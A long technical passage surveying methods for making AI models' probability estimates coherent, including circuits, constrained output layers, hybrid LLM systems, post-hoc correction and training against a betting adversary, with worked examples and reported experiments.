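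A program can compile a Bayesian network into a circuit before anyone queries it. *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017) traces this method to Adnan Darwiche and explains that enforcing smoothness takes little computation, unlike enforcing decomposability. Developers can also learn a circuit from data. Peharz reports that learned circuits are often competitive with models that can't answer such queries exactly, and that they have been neglected partly because people assume tractable models must perform worse.

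*Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) also uses circuits, with weights that sum to 1 by design, to predict several bytes of text together. This makes the distribution over those bytes coherent, but it doesn't make the model's answers about the world coherent.

When a circuit's variables *are* the events of interest, the guarantee of coherence holds for every question defined from those variables, under every setting of the parameters. It doesn't extend to other questions. The election circuit, for example, can't answer a question about a candidate's health because it has no leaf for health.

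### Output layers that cannot break a rule

A network can also compute a new distribution for each input. Many classifiers take an image or a document and assign a credence to each label in a long list. The last layer usually calculates these credences separately, so they can break logical rules that connect the labels. In *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) replace this layer with one that assigns a probability of exactly 0 to any combination of labels that breaks the rules.

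The layer multiplies two circuits. One, q, is a distribution over combinations of labels, and the rest of the network sets its parameters. The other, c, equals 1 for combinations that satisfy the rules and 0 for the rest. For an input x and a combination of labels y, the output is

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the total of q · c over all combinations, so that the results sum to 1.

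Suppose that the labels are A, B and "A or B", and that q treats them as independent, with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. Of the eight combinations, only three are possible:

| A, B, "A or B" | Probability under q | Output of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.21 | 0.477 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.09 | 0.205 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.14 | 0.318 |
| The five impossible combinations | 0.56 | 0 |

The layer outputs credences of 0.477 in A, 0.205 in B and 0.682 in "A or B", so the first two sum to the third. They aren't the nearest coherent credences, which were 0.433, 0.233 and 0.667. This matters less than it would for a correction step, because the layer is in place during training and the network learns whatever parameters make the final output fit the data.

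The computing time depends on calculating Z(x), which takes time proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes if they split up their variables in compatible ways. The constraint circuit can be large if the rules are complicated, but it can also be much smaller than a list of the permitted combinations. Ahmed and colleagues compare their method with an earlier layer, MultiplexNet, which needs the rules written out as a list of alternatives. For the task of finding paths across a map, that list would have trillions of entries.

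All the credences for an input come from one distribution, so they are fully coherent with one another. But the layer doesn't compare inputs, so if someone rewords a document without changing its meaning, the network may compute a different, equally coherent distribution. A mistaken rule would also be permanent, because training can't raise a probability that the structure fixes at 0.

Some layers with "coherent" in their name guarantee much less. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) deals with labels arranged in a hierarchy, where anything in a class also belongs to the classes above it. For instance, an X-ray of a stomach is also an X-ray of the gastrointestinal system. The paper's layer replaces each class's score with the highest score among that class and its subclasses, so a class can never score lower than one of its subclasses.

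In the election example, "A or B" is a class with A and B as subclasses. Coherence requires its score to equal the sum of theirs, 0.8, but the layer only ensures that it is at least as high as each of them. The layer would replace the score of 0.6 with the highest of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, which leaves all three scores unchanged. A bettor could still make a guaranteed profit of 0.067 per unit staked.

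The layer takes little compute to run but needs a special training loss. Suppose an X-ray shows the gastrointestinal system but not the stomach, and the network scores "stomach" at 0.3 and "gastrointestinal system" at 0.1. The layer raises the second score to 0.3 by copying the first. The usual loss would then push the stomach score up, because this also raises the gastrointestinal score. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz change the loss so that a class that applies can copy scores only from subclasses that also apply. Training then lowers the stomach score and raises the gastrointestinal score. The problem grows with the number of correct classes above a wrong one. With ten, the usual loss would lower the wrong score only if it was already above 10/11. The method remains in use, and *GHiML* (2026), which classifies seabed images, calls it the predominant framework for tasks of this kind.

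*Neural processes* guarantee a different part of coherence. These networks use known data points to predict the values at new ones. For example, one might use readings from some weather stations to forecast the temperature in Oslo and Bergen. In the simplest version, the conditional neural process, the joint forecast is the product of a separate forecast for each place. Marginals are therefore consistent by construction, since also asking about Bergen can't change the forecast for Oslo.

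This design also breaks conditioning, as Young (2026) explains in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*. The joint forecast treats Oslo and Bergen as independent, so by its own probabilities a reading from Bergen should leave the forecast for Oslo unchanged. But if someone adds that reading to the known data and runs the network again, the forecast for Oslo changes. A forecaster that plans to update this way departs from conditionalization, and Lewis's betting strategy exploits such plans.

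Young measures how far the forecast moves when one more point is added, and proves that, under mild conditions, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of known points. The network averages its representations of the points, so one more point shifts the average by about 1/n, and the gap grows with the square of the shift. Young considers the gap negligible above about 50 points but potentially serious below ten. However, Young points out that a gap of zero would mean the network ignored new evidence. Because the gap is the size of the update, a small gap shows only that one more point makes little difference, not that the network has learned to condition correctly.

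Later versions make different trade-offs. *Efficient Gaussian Neural Processes for Regression* (2021) lets the forecasts for different places be correlated and keeps the marginals consistent, but its updates are still not guaranteed to follow Bayes' rule. According to *Flow Matching Neural Processes* (2025), neural diffusion processes have consistent conditioning but inconsistent marginals. That paper's own model guarantees neither, but its training encourages both because every training example comes from a single underlying function. Its coherence is therefore learned rather than built in.

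### Language models that write the probability model

These layers need a fixed list of labels or variables, but a language model's users can ask about anything. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that developers once shaped a model's behaviour largely through its architecture but now do so mostly through data, which can produce behaviour that nobody knows how to specify in an architecture. Hybrid systems try to keep the advantages of both approaches. A language model identifies what is relevant to a question and sets up a small formal model, and an ordinary program then calculates the answers.

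*BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies this to decisions with two possible outcomes, such as whether to build a charging station for electric cars at a given location. The language model first describes situations that would favour each outcome and condenses them into a list of factors, such as how busy the road is. The program then picks 128 random combinations of factor values, and the language model rates the outcome for each on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The program converts these rough ratings to probabilities from 0% to 100% and uses them to learn a separate probability for each factor value. Finally, the language model identifies which factor values a description of a real location implies.

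To combine two factor values with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the program calculates

p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)).

Suppose a busy road has a value of 0.8, spare capacity in the electricity grid 0.6, and no spare capacity 0.3. The probability of building is then about 0.86 for a busy road with spare capacity and 0.63 without it. If the description doesn't mention the grid and both possibilities are equally likely, the answer is the average, about 0.74. The direct answer and the weighted average over explanations agree because the program computes one from the other. Potash found gaps between the two in language models that answered on their own.

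The agreement depends on the language model reading each description the same way every time. Agreement also doesn't show that the factors are good ones. The method assumes that the list is complete and that the factors are independent given the description. If the list included both "busy road" and "heavy traffic", each at 0.8, the formula would count the same fact twice and return 0.94, which would be coherent but overconfident. Even so, Feng and colleagues report that BIRD's probabilities agreed with human judgments in 30% more cases than the language model's own.

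*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model more freedom by having it write a complete *probabilistic program*, which is code that simulates a situation by making random choices. The test cases were short stories about sports tournaments, with questions about how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried and who would win the next match. The language model, Llama 3.1 70B, translated the observations and questions into code, added background knowledge, listed which quantities depended on which, and then wrote the program.

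To answer the questions, a computer runs the simulation many times, discards the runs that contradict the observations, and counts what happens in the rest. The answers are estimates, but they are exactly coherent if they all come from the same runs. If 500 of 1,000 simulated elections go to the first candidate and 300 to the second, then exactly 800 go to one or the other. Answers that a program approximates separately may not be coherent. Sharing the runs is slow, however, and Wong and colleagues halved the number of samples for their most complicated stories because so many runs were discarded.

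The guarantee covers only the quantities in one program. Wong and colleagues simulated ten participants per story, each with a newly written program, and nothing ensures that two programs agree. Someone who asked about A in one session and "A or B" in another could get answers from two different simulations. There are also few safeguards against a bad program. The language model scores candidate translations and background descriptions, but the only test of the finished program is whether it runs and returns results. The study aimed to match people's judgments, and the system did so better than the language model alone. Because people's judgments can be wrong, this is weak evidence about the system's accuracy as a forecaster.

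Some newer hybrids give up the guarantee of coherence by mixing the formal answer with an informal one. *CHAIN* (2026) forecasts an event by collecting chains of causes that could bring it about. It combines them with a "noisy-OR" rule, which treats the chains as independent and assumes the event fails to happen only if every chain fails. In one example, 39 chains gave a probability of 0.99999, a figure that 39 chains with a 26% chance each would be enough to produce. The language model's own estimate was 0.60, and the system mixed the two, with a weight of 0.6 on the chains, to get 0.84.

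Mixing makes sense when the formal part is so overconfident, but it reintroduces incoherence. Suppose a formal model gives the coherent answers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8 in the election example, while a language model gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. With the same weights as above, the mixture gives "A or B" a probability of 0.72, which is 0.08 too low. CHAIN's weighting is also adaptive, and if the weight differs between related questions, the mixture can be incoherent even when both models are coherent.

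### Correcting finished answers

A correction step works with any model, including one available only through an interface, but it guarantees coherence only among the answers collected.

The basic tool is projection, which replaces a set of credences with the nearest coherent one and, as the accuracy argument showed, improves the total Brier score in every world. Joel Predd, Daniel Osherson and colleagues developed it in 2008 to combine the forecasts of human experts. Real experts contradict themselves and skip questions, so the method looks for the coherent forecasts that are closest overall to everything the experts said. If every expert is coherent and answers every question, the result is the simple average, which works well in that case.

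With many events, the number of worlds again makes an exact projection take too much computation. A faster procedure corrects one small group of related events at a time and cycles through the groups until the probabilities stop changing. The result is guaranteed to be coherent within each group but not across all of them, like the system that passed every check on four or fewer of the five judges in a ring.

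Projection also ignores why the forecasts differ. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* warns that a naive projection may "steal" strength from one forecast to give to another. In its example, a candidate is given a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%, and projection moves both forecasts to 0.45. If the forecaster had researched the first question thoroughly and guessed at the second, projection would make the first forecast worse to improve the second. The total score still improves, but a user who cares only about the first question is worse off. The corrected forecasts also imply, oddly, that the candidate has no chance of winning by between 1% and 5%.

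*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* proposes re-examining the evidence instead. A language model's forecast usually comes with reasons, unlike the output of a statistical formula, and the reasons behind the two forecasts may conflict. Reasoning over all the evidence together could produce a single view of the race, from which both probabilities would follow. This seems a better way to find out which forecast was wrong, but it relies on the language model's judgment rather than on geometry, so it doesn't guarantee a better total score as projection does.

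Early correction steps for language models worked on true-or-false answers instead of probabilities. BeliefBank, which Nora Kassner and colleagues introduced in 2021, stored a model's answers about everyday things, along with rules such as "a bird is not a fish". A maximum satisfiability solver then flipped the answers that clashed most with the rest, weighing the model's confidence against the rules. The system could also add relevant stored answers to the prompt for later questions. ConCoRD, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, didn't need handwritten rules. It generated several candidate answers to each question, used a second model to predict which answers supported or contradicted one another, and used a solver to pick the most compatible set.

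Neither system guaranteed consistency. The solver could leave a rule broken if the model was confident enough, and in ConCoRD the second model could misjudge how two sentences were related. Even a complete success would have produced only a single consistent set of claims marked true or false, with no way to express uncertainty.

ArbitrageForecaster, by Paleka and colleagues, does something similar with probabilities. Given a question, it generates logically related ones, such as the negation or a paraphrase, and asks an ordinary language model to forecast all of them. It then calculates the set of consistent forecasts that would give a trader the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and returns the forecast for the original question.

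The trader in this calculation deals with a market that uses the logarithmic score, so for a claim and its negation, the correction takes the midpoint in log-odds, whereas projection takes it in probability. If the model gives a claim 0.01 and its negation 0.89, projection would move them to 0.06 and 0.94, while the ArbitrageForecaster's method gives about 0.034 and 0.966. The method moves near-certain forecasts less than projection does.

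The corrected forecaster isn't guaranteed to be consistent, even on the check it uses. Suppose the model gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase of it 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. For the first question, the ArbitrageForecaster combines 0.5 and 0.6 and returns about 0.55. For the second, it combines 0.6 and 0.7 and returns about 0.65. It corrects each answer using a different set of related questions, so the answers don't all come from one set of probabilities.

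Applying the method to its own output narrows such gaps, but with pairs of questions, each further round doubles the number of answers needed, so four rounds can take 16 calls to the model for a single forecast. Paleka and colleagues tried up to four rounds with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The answers became more consistent on the checks used for the correction. They improved most on negation and least on the check that compares a forecast with its weighted average over whether another event happens. Correcting for paraphrases as well as negations didn't undo the gains on negation.

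Despite these gains, the corrected forecaster was not reliably more consistent on checks that the correction did not use, and its forecasts were not reliably more accurate. The experiments covered only a few combinations of checks because of the cost, so trying more might give better results.

The lack of improvement in accuracy doesn't contradict the accuracy theorem, because the theorem is about the total score for a group of related forecasts. Suppose the model gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The correction moves them to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the claim turns out true, the forecast for the negation improves by slightly more than the forecast for the claim worsens, so the total score is better. But the ArbitrageForecaster returns only the forecast for the claim, which is now worse. The theorem also assumes that the questions are related in the stated way, and here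 a language model wrote most of the related questions. Paleka and colleagues used further calls to a language model to reject faulty ones, but this can't catch every mistake.

### Errors in translation

That last difficulty affects every method described here when questions are asked in ordinary language. A circuit guarantees coherence among formal events, but something still has to match each sentence to one of those events. Suppose a user asks the election circuit whether one of the two front-runners will win, and a language model translates the question as A instead of "A or B". The circuit returns 0.5, and it also returns 0.5 for the first candidate and 0.3 for the second. Every calculation is correct, yet a bettor who understands the question can make a sure profit of 0.3.

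Such mistakes are common in the closely related task of translating text into formal logic. *FOL-Proof* (2026) tested ways of checking language models' translations and found that 43% of those in one of its datasets (1,288 of 3,000) were malformed. A malformed translation is less dangerous than one that is well formed but wrong, because a program can't read it and will stop, while the wrong one goes unnoticed.

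*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists the forms that such errors take, drawing partly on a study of 604,000 faulty translations by students. A translator may drop a "not", confuse "all" with "some", leave out the condition in an "if" sentence, or get the scope of a word wrong. For example, "if any poll puts her ahead, she will win" is a much stronger claim than "if every poll puts her ahead, she will win", though the sentences differ by one word and their formal versions differ mainly in where a bracket goes. In a text of several sentences, the translator can also invent a statement, omit one, or contradict another.

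The hybrid systems are especially prone to this problem, since in BIRD and in the work of Wong and colleagues a language model reads the description of every new case. A designer could add a step that checks whether two questions mean the same thing, but a language model would normally have to do the checking, and its answer may also depend on the wording. If the model translates the same question differently in two sessions, the formal part will return two answers, each coherent with everything else in its own session. Removing this kind of incoherence requires training the language model to respond coherently to related sentences.

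## Can a model be trained to be coherent?

In principle, a model could become coherent without anyone training it for coherence. It would only have to learn the right probability for each question separately, because the right probabilities are always consistent with one another.

### Why ordinary training might be enough

Suppose a developer trains a model on questions with known outcomes, adjusting its parameters to improve its average Brier score. Because the Brier score is proper, the model gets the best average score by answering each question with the frequency of that kind of event, such as 0.43 for events that happen 43% of the time. When A and B exclude each other, the frequency of "A or B" is the sum of their frequencies, so a model with the best possible score on all three questions would be coherent.

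A model whose expected score was close to the best possible would be nearly coherent. An answer that differs from the true probability by e worsens the expected score by e². If a model's expected score is within 0.0001 of the best possible on every question in a related group, each answer is within 0.01 of the true probability. Because the true probabilities are coherent, a bettor could guarantee a profit of at most 0.01 per unit staked against the model.

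Pres and colleagues say this kind of training leads to consistent answers only if the process that generates the data has regularities, the model is expressive enough to capture them, and the training data covers enough cases. They consider coverage the pressing problem, since developers are close to using up the data they can easily get.

The training set also has to cover questions and their negations evenly. Suppose 60% of its questions resolve to "no", whether they ask "Will X happen?" or "Will X fail to happen?", because people tend to ask about dramatic possibilities. A model that knows nothing else about a question gets its best score by answering 0.4 to both forms, and those answers sum to 0.8 instead of 1. As in Dragonevskiy's two-author theorem, a question's phrasing carries information in training that it doesn't carry in use.

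Outcomes are also a weak signal. Suppose the true probabilities in the election example are the coherent ones nearest to the agent's credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, so that each credence is off by 0.067. This error worsens the agent's expected Brier score by only 0.0044 per question. On a typical question, chance shifts the difference between the agent's score and that of the true probabilities by about 15 times as much. A coherence check can detect the error from the three answers alone, but detecting it from outcomes at two standard errors would take around 900 independent ones.

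Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, add that similar events can be rare, as presidential elections are, and that a model can memorize outcomes. Once it has memorized that a training question ended in "yes", a forecast of 1 gets the best score, so repeated training on the same questions pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1. A forecasting model can earn a high reward for an unsupported extreme guess, whereas a model doing mathematics can hardly reach the right answer without sound steps.

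One proposed remedy is to use a later forecast, rather than the outcome, as the training target. Suppose a rocket has an even chance of passing a test next month, and its launch will succeed with probability 0.8 if it passes and 0.2 if it fails. Today's correct forecast is 0.5. An accurate prediction market price after the test will be either 0.8 or 0.2. These prices average 0.5, as do the outcomes 1 and 0, but they vary much less. The method relies on the martingale property of good forecasts, which means that today's forecast equals the expected value of a later one.

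### What happened when a model trained on outcomes

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, came close to testing whether training on outcomes is enough. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and about 52,000 questions that language models had written from news articles. A sample question written by the same method is about who will become prime minister of Ukraine.

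For each news question, the model gave one answer and a probability q that it was right. Its reward included 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance c of being right, the expected reward is 2cq − q², which is highest when q = c, so the model does best by reporting the actual chance that its answer is right.

That best value is c², so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.01. Training on this reward alone did little to encourage good guesses on hard questions, and the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near 0 about 40% of the time. The researchers therefore added 1 to the reward for any right answer. This raises the expected reward for the 10% guess to 0.11 without changing the best q, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

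Nothing in the reward compared one answer with another. After training, Chandak and colleagues ran the ten consistency checks by Paleka and colleagues, which measure a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee. The average violation fell by 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. (The paper's main text puts the improvement at 44%, which doesn't match its detailed results.) The results varied a great deal between checks:

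| Check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and something it implies | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| An "and" claim and its parts | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| A claim and a paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| A forecast and its average over whether another event happens | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| A claim and its negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |

Ordinary training made the model somewhat more coherent overall but less coherent about negation, the simplest relation. The uneven mix of questions may be the reason. Only 2,000 of the 54,000 questions asked for the probability of a yes-or-no claim. If most of those had the answer "no", training would have lowered the probabilities the model gave to both a claim and its negation.

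Lee and colleagues propose widening the coverage by also rewarding a forecaster for its answers to related questions. A model that forecasts a presidential election might also have to predict whether the candidate will lead the polls in October and whether two candidates will form an alliance. Language models could write these questions and look up the answers. A lucky guess about the winner would then earn only one of several rewards, while a good understanding of the race would earn most of them.

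### Learning from a coherent teacher

A program that can calculate the correct probability can give the model that number, such as 0.43, as its training target instead of a 0 or a 1. This removes the random noise in outcomes, so a single example can give as much information as hundreds of outcomes. If all the program's answers come from one probability distribution, a model that copied them exactly would be coherent.

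Andrews describes a 2026 paper in *Nature Communications* by Linlu Qiu, Fei Sha and colleagues that used this approach. They found that language models did not apply Bayes' rule correctly. Fine-tuning the models on a Bayesian model's predictions greatly improved their performance, and the gains carried over to new tasks.

Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson showed in 2023 that a language model trained on synthetic text can also become more coherent by *self-training*, which means learning from its own output. Self-training makes a model's answers more consistent with one another, but it doesn't give the model new facts about the world.

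A teacher is available only where someone can write down the correct Bayesian model, and anyone who has that model could use it to answer the questions directly. Teaching is therefore worthwhile mainly if it makes the student more coherent on questions the teacher can't answer. The gains on new tasks are encouraging, but they don't show that the student's forecasts of wars or elections would be coherent.

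### Penalties for breaking logical rules

A developer who knows how some claims are related can add a penalty for answers that break the rules. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced the best-known such penalty, the *semantic loss*. If each claim is independently drawn as true or false, with the network's credence as its probability of being true, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the result obeys the rule.

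For the election agent, the chance of drawing a possible combination is 0.44, so the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. Training that lowers the loss makes impossible combinations less likely. But this isn't the same as making credences coherent, as a comparison with guaranteed profit shows for a forecaster's credences in rain and no rain:

| Rain, no rain | Coherent? | Semantic loss | Guaranteed profit |
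|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | Yes | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.2 | No | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The semantic loss is zero only when the network is certain of one possible world, and it penalizes an honest 50–50 forecast more than a confident, incoherent one. This is reasonable for questions of fact, such as whether a bird is a fish, where the network should become certain, but in forecasting it encourages unwarranted certainty.

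Several groups have adapted rule-based losses to models that generate text. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) addresses the problem that a language model's words aren't independent of one another. Its method samples an output from the model and approximates the loss for outputs close to that sample. This improved accuracy and consistency on tasks with structured outputs. Diego Calanzone, Stefano Teso and Antonio Vergari then fine-tuned language models with a loss based on a fixed set of facts and rules. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* presents its training method as a generalization of this work that replaces the fixed set with an adversary that searches for violations.

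A more recent test suggests that the semantic loss matters most where the rules are strict. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), language models wrote the rules for 18 prediction tasks. Networks trained without the rules had apparently learned the easy ones through ordinary training. They were more than 98% consistent on the simpler tasks, but only 11% consistent on sudoku. Adding the loss hardly changed the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, but it raised the sudoku score by 0.11 to 0.15.

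### Answers that stop drifting

Other training is meant to make models coherent over time. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked models to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one context. The context includes the model's earlier answers but no new outside information, so by the martingale property, the model's average probability for each option should stay the same from one answer to the next.

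For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the averages drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers shortened this phase by first asking the model the question in the normal way and then placing its answers, called *seed answers*, in the prompt.

Kim and colleagues train the model to match its earlier predictions to those it would reach later, on average. Their method simulates several runs of answers and averages the model's predictions across runs at two points up to six answers apart. It then keeps the later average fixed and moves the earlier one towards it. For example, if the probability of option A averages 0.5 at the first answer and 0.7 at the fifth, the first prediction moves towards 0.7. They prove that a model with a small enough loss is approximately a martingale, provided that the loss covers every pair of points.

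They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Drift fell substantially on that test and on two others that the training hadn't used. Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of what the original models achieved when asked once. The effect on calibration was less clear. For Llama, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was:

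| Test | Original model, asked once | Original model, five seed answers | Trained model, five seed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.107 | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| AI2-ARC (science) | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.085 |
| TinyMMLU (mixed subjects) | 0.246 | 0.128 | 0.157 |

Training helped on the first two tests, but on TinyMMLU the seed answers alone did better. With a single seed answer, the trained model's gap on AI2-ARC was 0.194, worse than the original model's. Kim and colleagues conclude that less drift doesn't guarantee better calibration.

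Stable probabilities can also be less accurate. On CommonsenseQA, the original Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% when the researchers averaged a long run of its answers without seeds. A model that ignored its earlier answers would satisfy the martingale property perfectly. Since those answers contain no outside evidence, this training also doesn't show whether the model would respond properly to real evidence.

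### Putting coherence into the objective

Pres and colleagues argue that these methods are versions of one procedure. A *consistency function* scores a group of answers to related questions, and the developer optimizes it together with the usual training objective. They describe three ways to combine the two:

- A *hard constraint* allows only those parameter settings for which the answers are consistent, and looks for the best of them by the usual objective.
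- A *soft penalty* subtracts an amount for inconsistency, and a weight sets how much it counts.
- *Posterior regularization* finds the consistent distribution of answers closest to the model's own and trains the model towards it.

For the election agent, posterior regularization would, like a projection, find coherent credences near 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 and use them as training targets. The exact targets depend on how closeness is measured, and Pres and colleagues use a measure based on probabilities of answers instead of squared distance. Even the hard constraint guarantees much less than a coherent structure would, because it covers only the groups of questions that the developer puts into the objective.

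Pres and colleagues don't say which consistency function to use for probabilities. Andrews suggests using the guaranteed profit. It is zero for every coherent assignment and positive for every incoherent one, unlike the semantic loss. It also covers every relation between events, unlike a collection of separate checks. A developer would list the worlds first and define events as combinations of them, so the relations between events would be known from the start.

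The bettor's stakes also show how the answers should change. If a credence rises slightly, the guaranteed profit falls by the bettor's stake on that event times the rise. The election agent should therefore lower its credences in A and B and raise its credence in "A or B", all by equal amounts, which leads directly to the nearest coherent point.

However, a network may not follow that path. Its answers depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers its credence in A will change other credences too. Training may end at a different coherent point, where the accuracy theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement.

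Andrews also recommends asking the model about the same events in several wordings, so that the penalty includes disagreements between its answers. A second model could look for sets of questions on which the first is incoherent. The first model should keep to one role within each set, such as a weather forecaster, because answers given as two characters needn't agree. Andrews's paper is a proposal and reports no training experiments.

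### Training against a bettor

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* reports experiments with a penalty of this kind. Dragonevskiy first measured how much guaranteed profit a bettor could make from small models before they were trained with the penalty. He asked the models about simple statements on capitals, mountains, rivers, ages and invented objects, using yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. Within a single format, the median profit was at most 0.024 for Qwen2.5 models. He had planned to abandon the project if it was below 0.05.

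But the median didn't reflect two large problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, often gave a claim and its negation probabilities that didn't sum to 1. Models also gave different answers in the two formats. A bettor who bought in one format and sold in the other made an average of 0.151 per unit staked against the 1.5-billion model and 0.064 against the 7-billion model. The larger model was nearly coherent about capitals, but the median guaranteed profit against it was above 0.4 on questions about which of two mountains is higher and which of two rivers is longer.

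The training penalized these two faults. When the model's credences in a claim and its negation didn't sum to 1, the penalty was half the distance between their sum and 1. When its answers differed between two formats of the same question, the penalty was half the difference. Four runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model combined this penalty with ordinary training on true and false statements, and four control runs used the ordinary training alone.

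The guaranteed profit on negations fell from 0.237 before training to 0.003. But in half of the runs, the credences became coherent by ceasing to track the truth. These runs did no better than chance on questions that required chaining two comparisons, such as whether A is taller than C given that A is taller than B and B is taller than C, while the control runs averaged 95%. In some of them, every credence had moved to 0.5, while in others the credences were extreme and consistent with one another but had little to do with the facts.

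These are *trivial solutions*, answers that satisfy a coherence penalty without containing any useful information. A credence of 0.5 in everything satisfies both penalties here, since 0.5 and 0.5 sum to 1 and the answer is the same in any two formats. Richer sets of questions rule out this solution. In the election example, credences of 0.5 in A, in B and in "A or B" are incoherent. But a model could still give 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 in every election, or always be certain that the candidate whose name comes first in the alphabet will win. No set of coherence checks can exclude all such solutions, because the checks don't compare credences with what happened.

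A measure of accuracy can rule them out. In theory, it doesn't conflict with the coherence penalty, since the true probabilities minimize both. The runs that collapsed already included one such measure in the ordinary training on facts, but it didn't score the credences the bettor was betting on.

Dragonevskiy's second experiment added one. Whenever the truth of a claim in a bet was known, the model also received a Brier penalty, with the opposite target for the claim's negation. Claims about invented objects had no target, because 0.5 is an honest answer there. He ran the main version and the control ten times each:

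| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts, bettor and Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on a claim and its negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit between two formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73% | 94% | 91% |

The model became far more coherent about negation and lost no accuracy on new facts. The small drop on chains is within the variation between runs. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set, and one of the other two narrowly missed it.

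The Brier penalty probably did much to prevent the collapse, but other things changed too. The main version gave the bettor's penalty less than a third of its earlier weight, and a new procedure saved the model every 200 steps and kept the version with the best mix of accuracy and coherence. The lower weight wasn't essential, since four further runs with the original weight also stayed accurate. Those runs also used the selection procedure, so they don't show whether it was essential.

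The control runs bear on the argument for ordinary training because their loss was the logarithmic score, which is proper. Their accuracy rose by 28 percentage points, but they ended up no more coherent than they had started. Adding the Brier penalty without the bettor lowered the profit on negations to 0.118, because the penalty scored claims and negations against matching targets, but it left the profit between formats at 0.137. A proper score might still produce coherence with much more data, but in this experiment only a penalty that compared the two formats brought them closer together.

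Even then, the mean profit was 0.041, so answers in the two formats still differed by about 8 percentage points on average. Medians can also make the result look better than it is. When Dragonevskiy repeated the training with Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family, the median profit on negations fell to almost exactly zero, but the mean was still 0.076, so a minority of claims must have remained badly incoherent.

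### Larger models and extreme confidence

The same settings worked less well with the 7-billion-parameter model. The profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero and the profit between formats roughly halved, but one of the four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. Halving the weight on the bettor's penalty gave healthy results in two runs, as did raising the weight on the Brier penalty. The method may just need new settings for each model size, though four runs are too few to be sure.

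Coherence is also harder to interpret in larger models. Dragonevskiy measured how far credences were from 0.5, on a scale where a credence of 0.5 scores 0, 0.9 scores about 0.53, 0.99 about 0.92 and certainty 1. Before any training against a bettor, the 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1 on almost every type of question, including questions about invented objects, where it had no basis for certainty. As with Jev's confident answers, a low incoherence score can reflect mere confidence, so part of the apparent gain in coherence with size was not a real improvement.

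This isn't an inevitable effect of size or training. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from another developer, was much more confident about real facts than about invented objects, as it should be. Anyone who reports a fall in incoherence after training should also report how confident the answers are, and whether the model is more confident when it has more information.

### New relations and new wordings

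A trained model is useful only if it stays coherent on questions that weren't in its training. The evidence on new relations is mixed. Dragonevskiy tested *transitivity*, the rule that if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. The training had never penalized violations of this rule, but the average profit from them fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015. Training on facts alone raised it to 0.020. The bets on negations had used the same words, such as "higher than", which may explain the improvement. In the first experiment, violations involving "and" didn't fall below their original level. A trained model can therefore be almost perfectly coherent on a claim and its negation and still give "A and B" a probability that doesn't fit the probabilities of A and B.

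A new wording caused less trouble. The bets in training used a Russian phrase for "it is not the case that". When the test bets used a phrase meaning "it is false that", which Phi-3.5-mini had never seen in a bet, the median profit rose from nearly zero to 0.005, still far below the 0.126 for a model trained only on facts. The test covered only one new phrase, in sentences built from the same templates.

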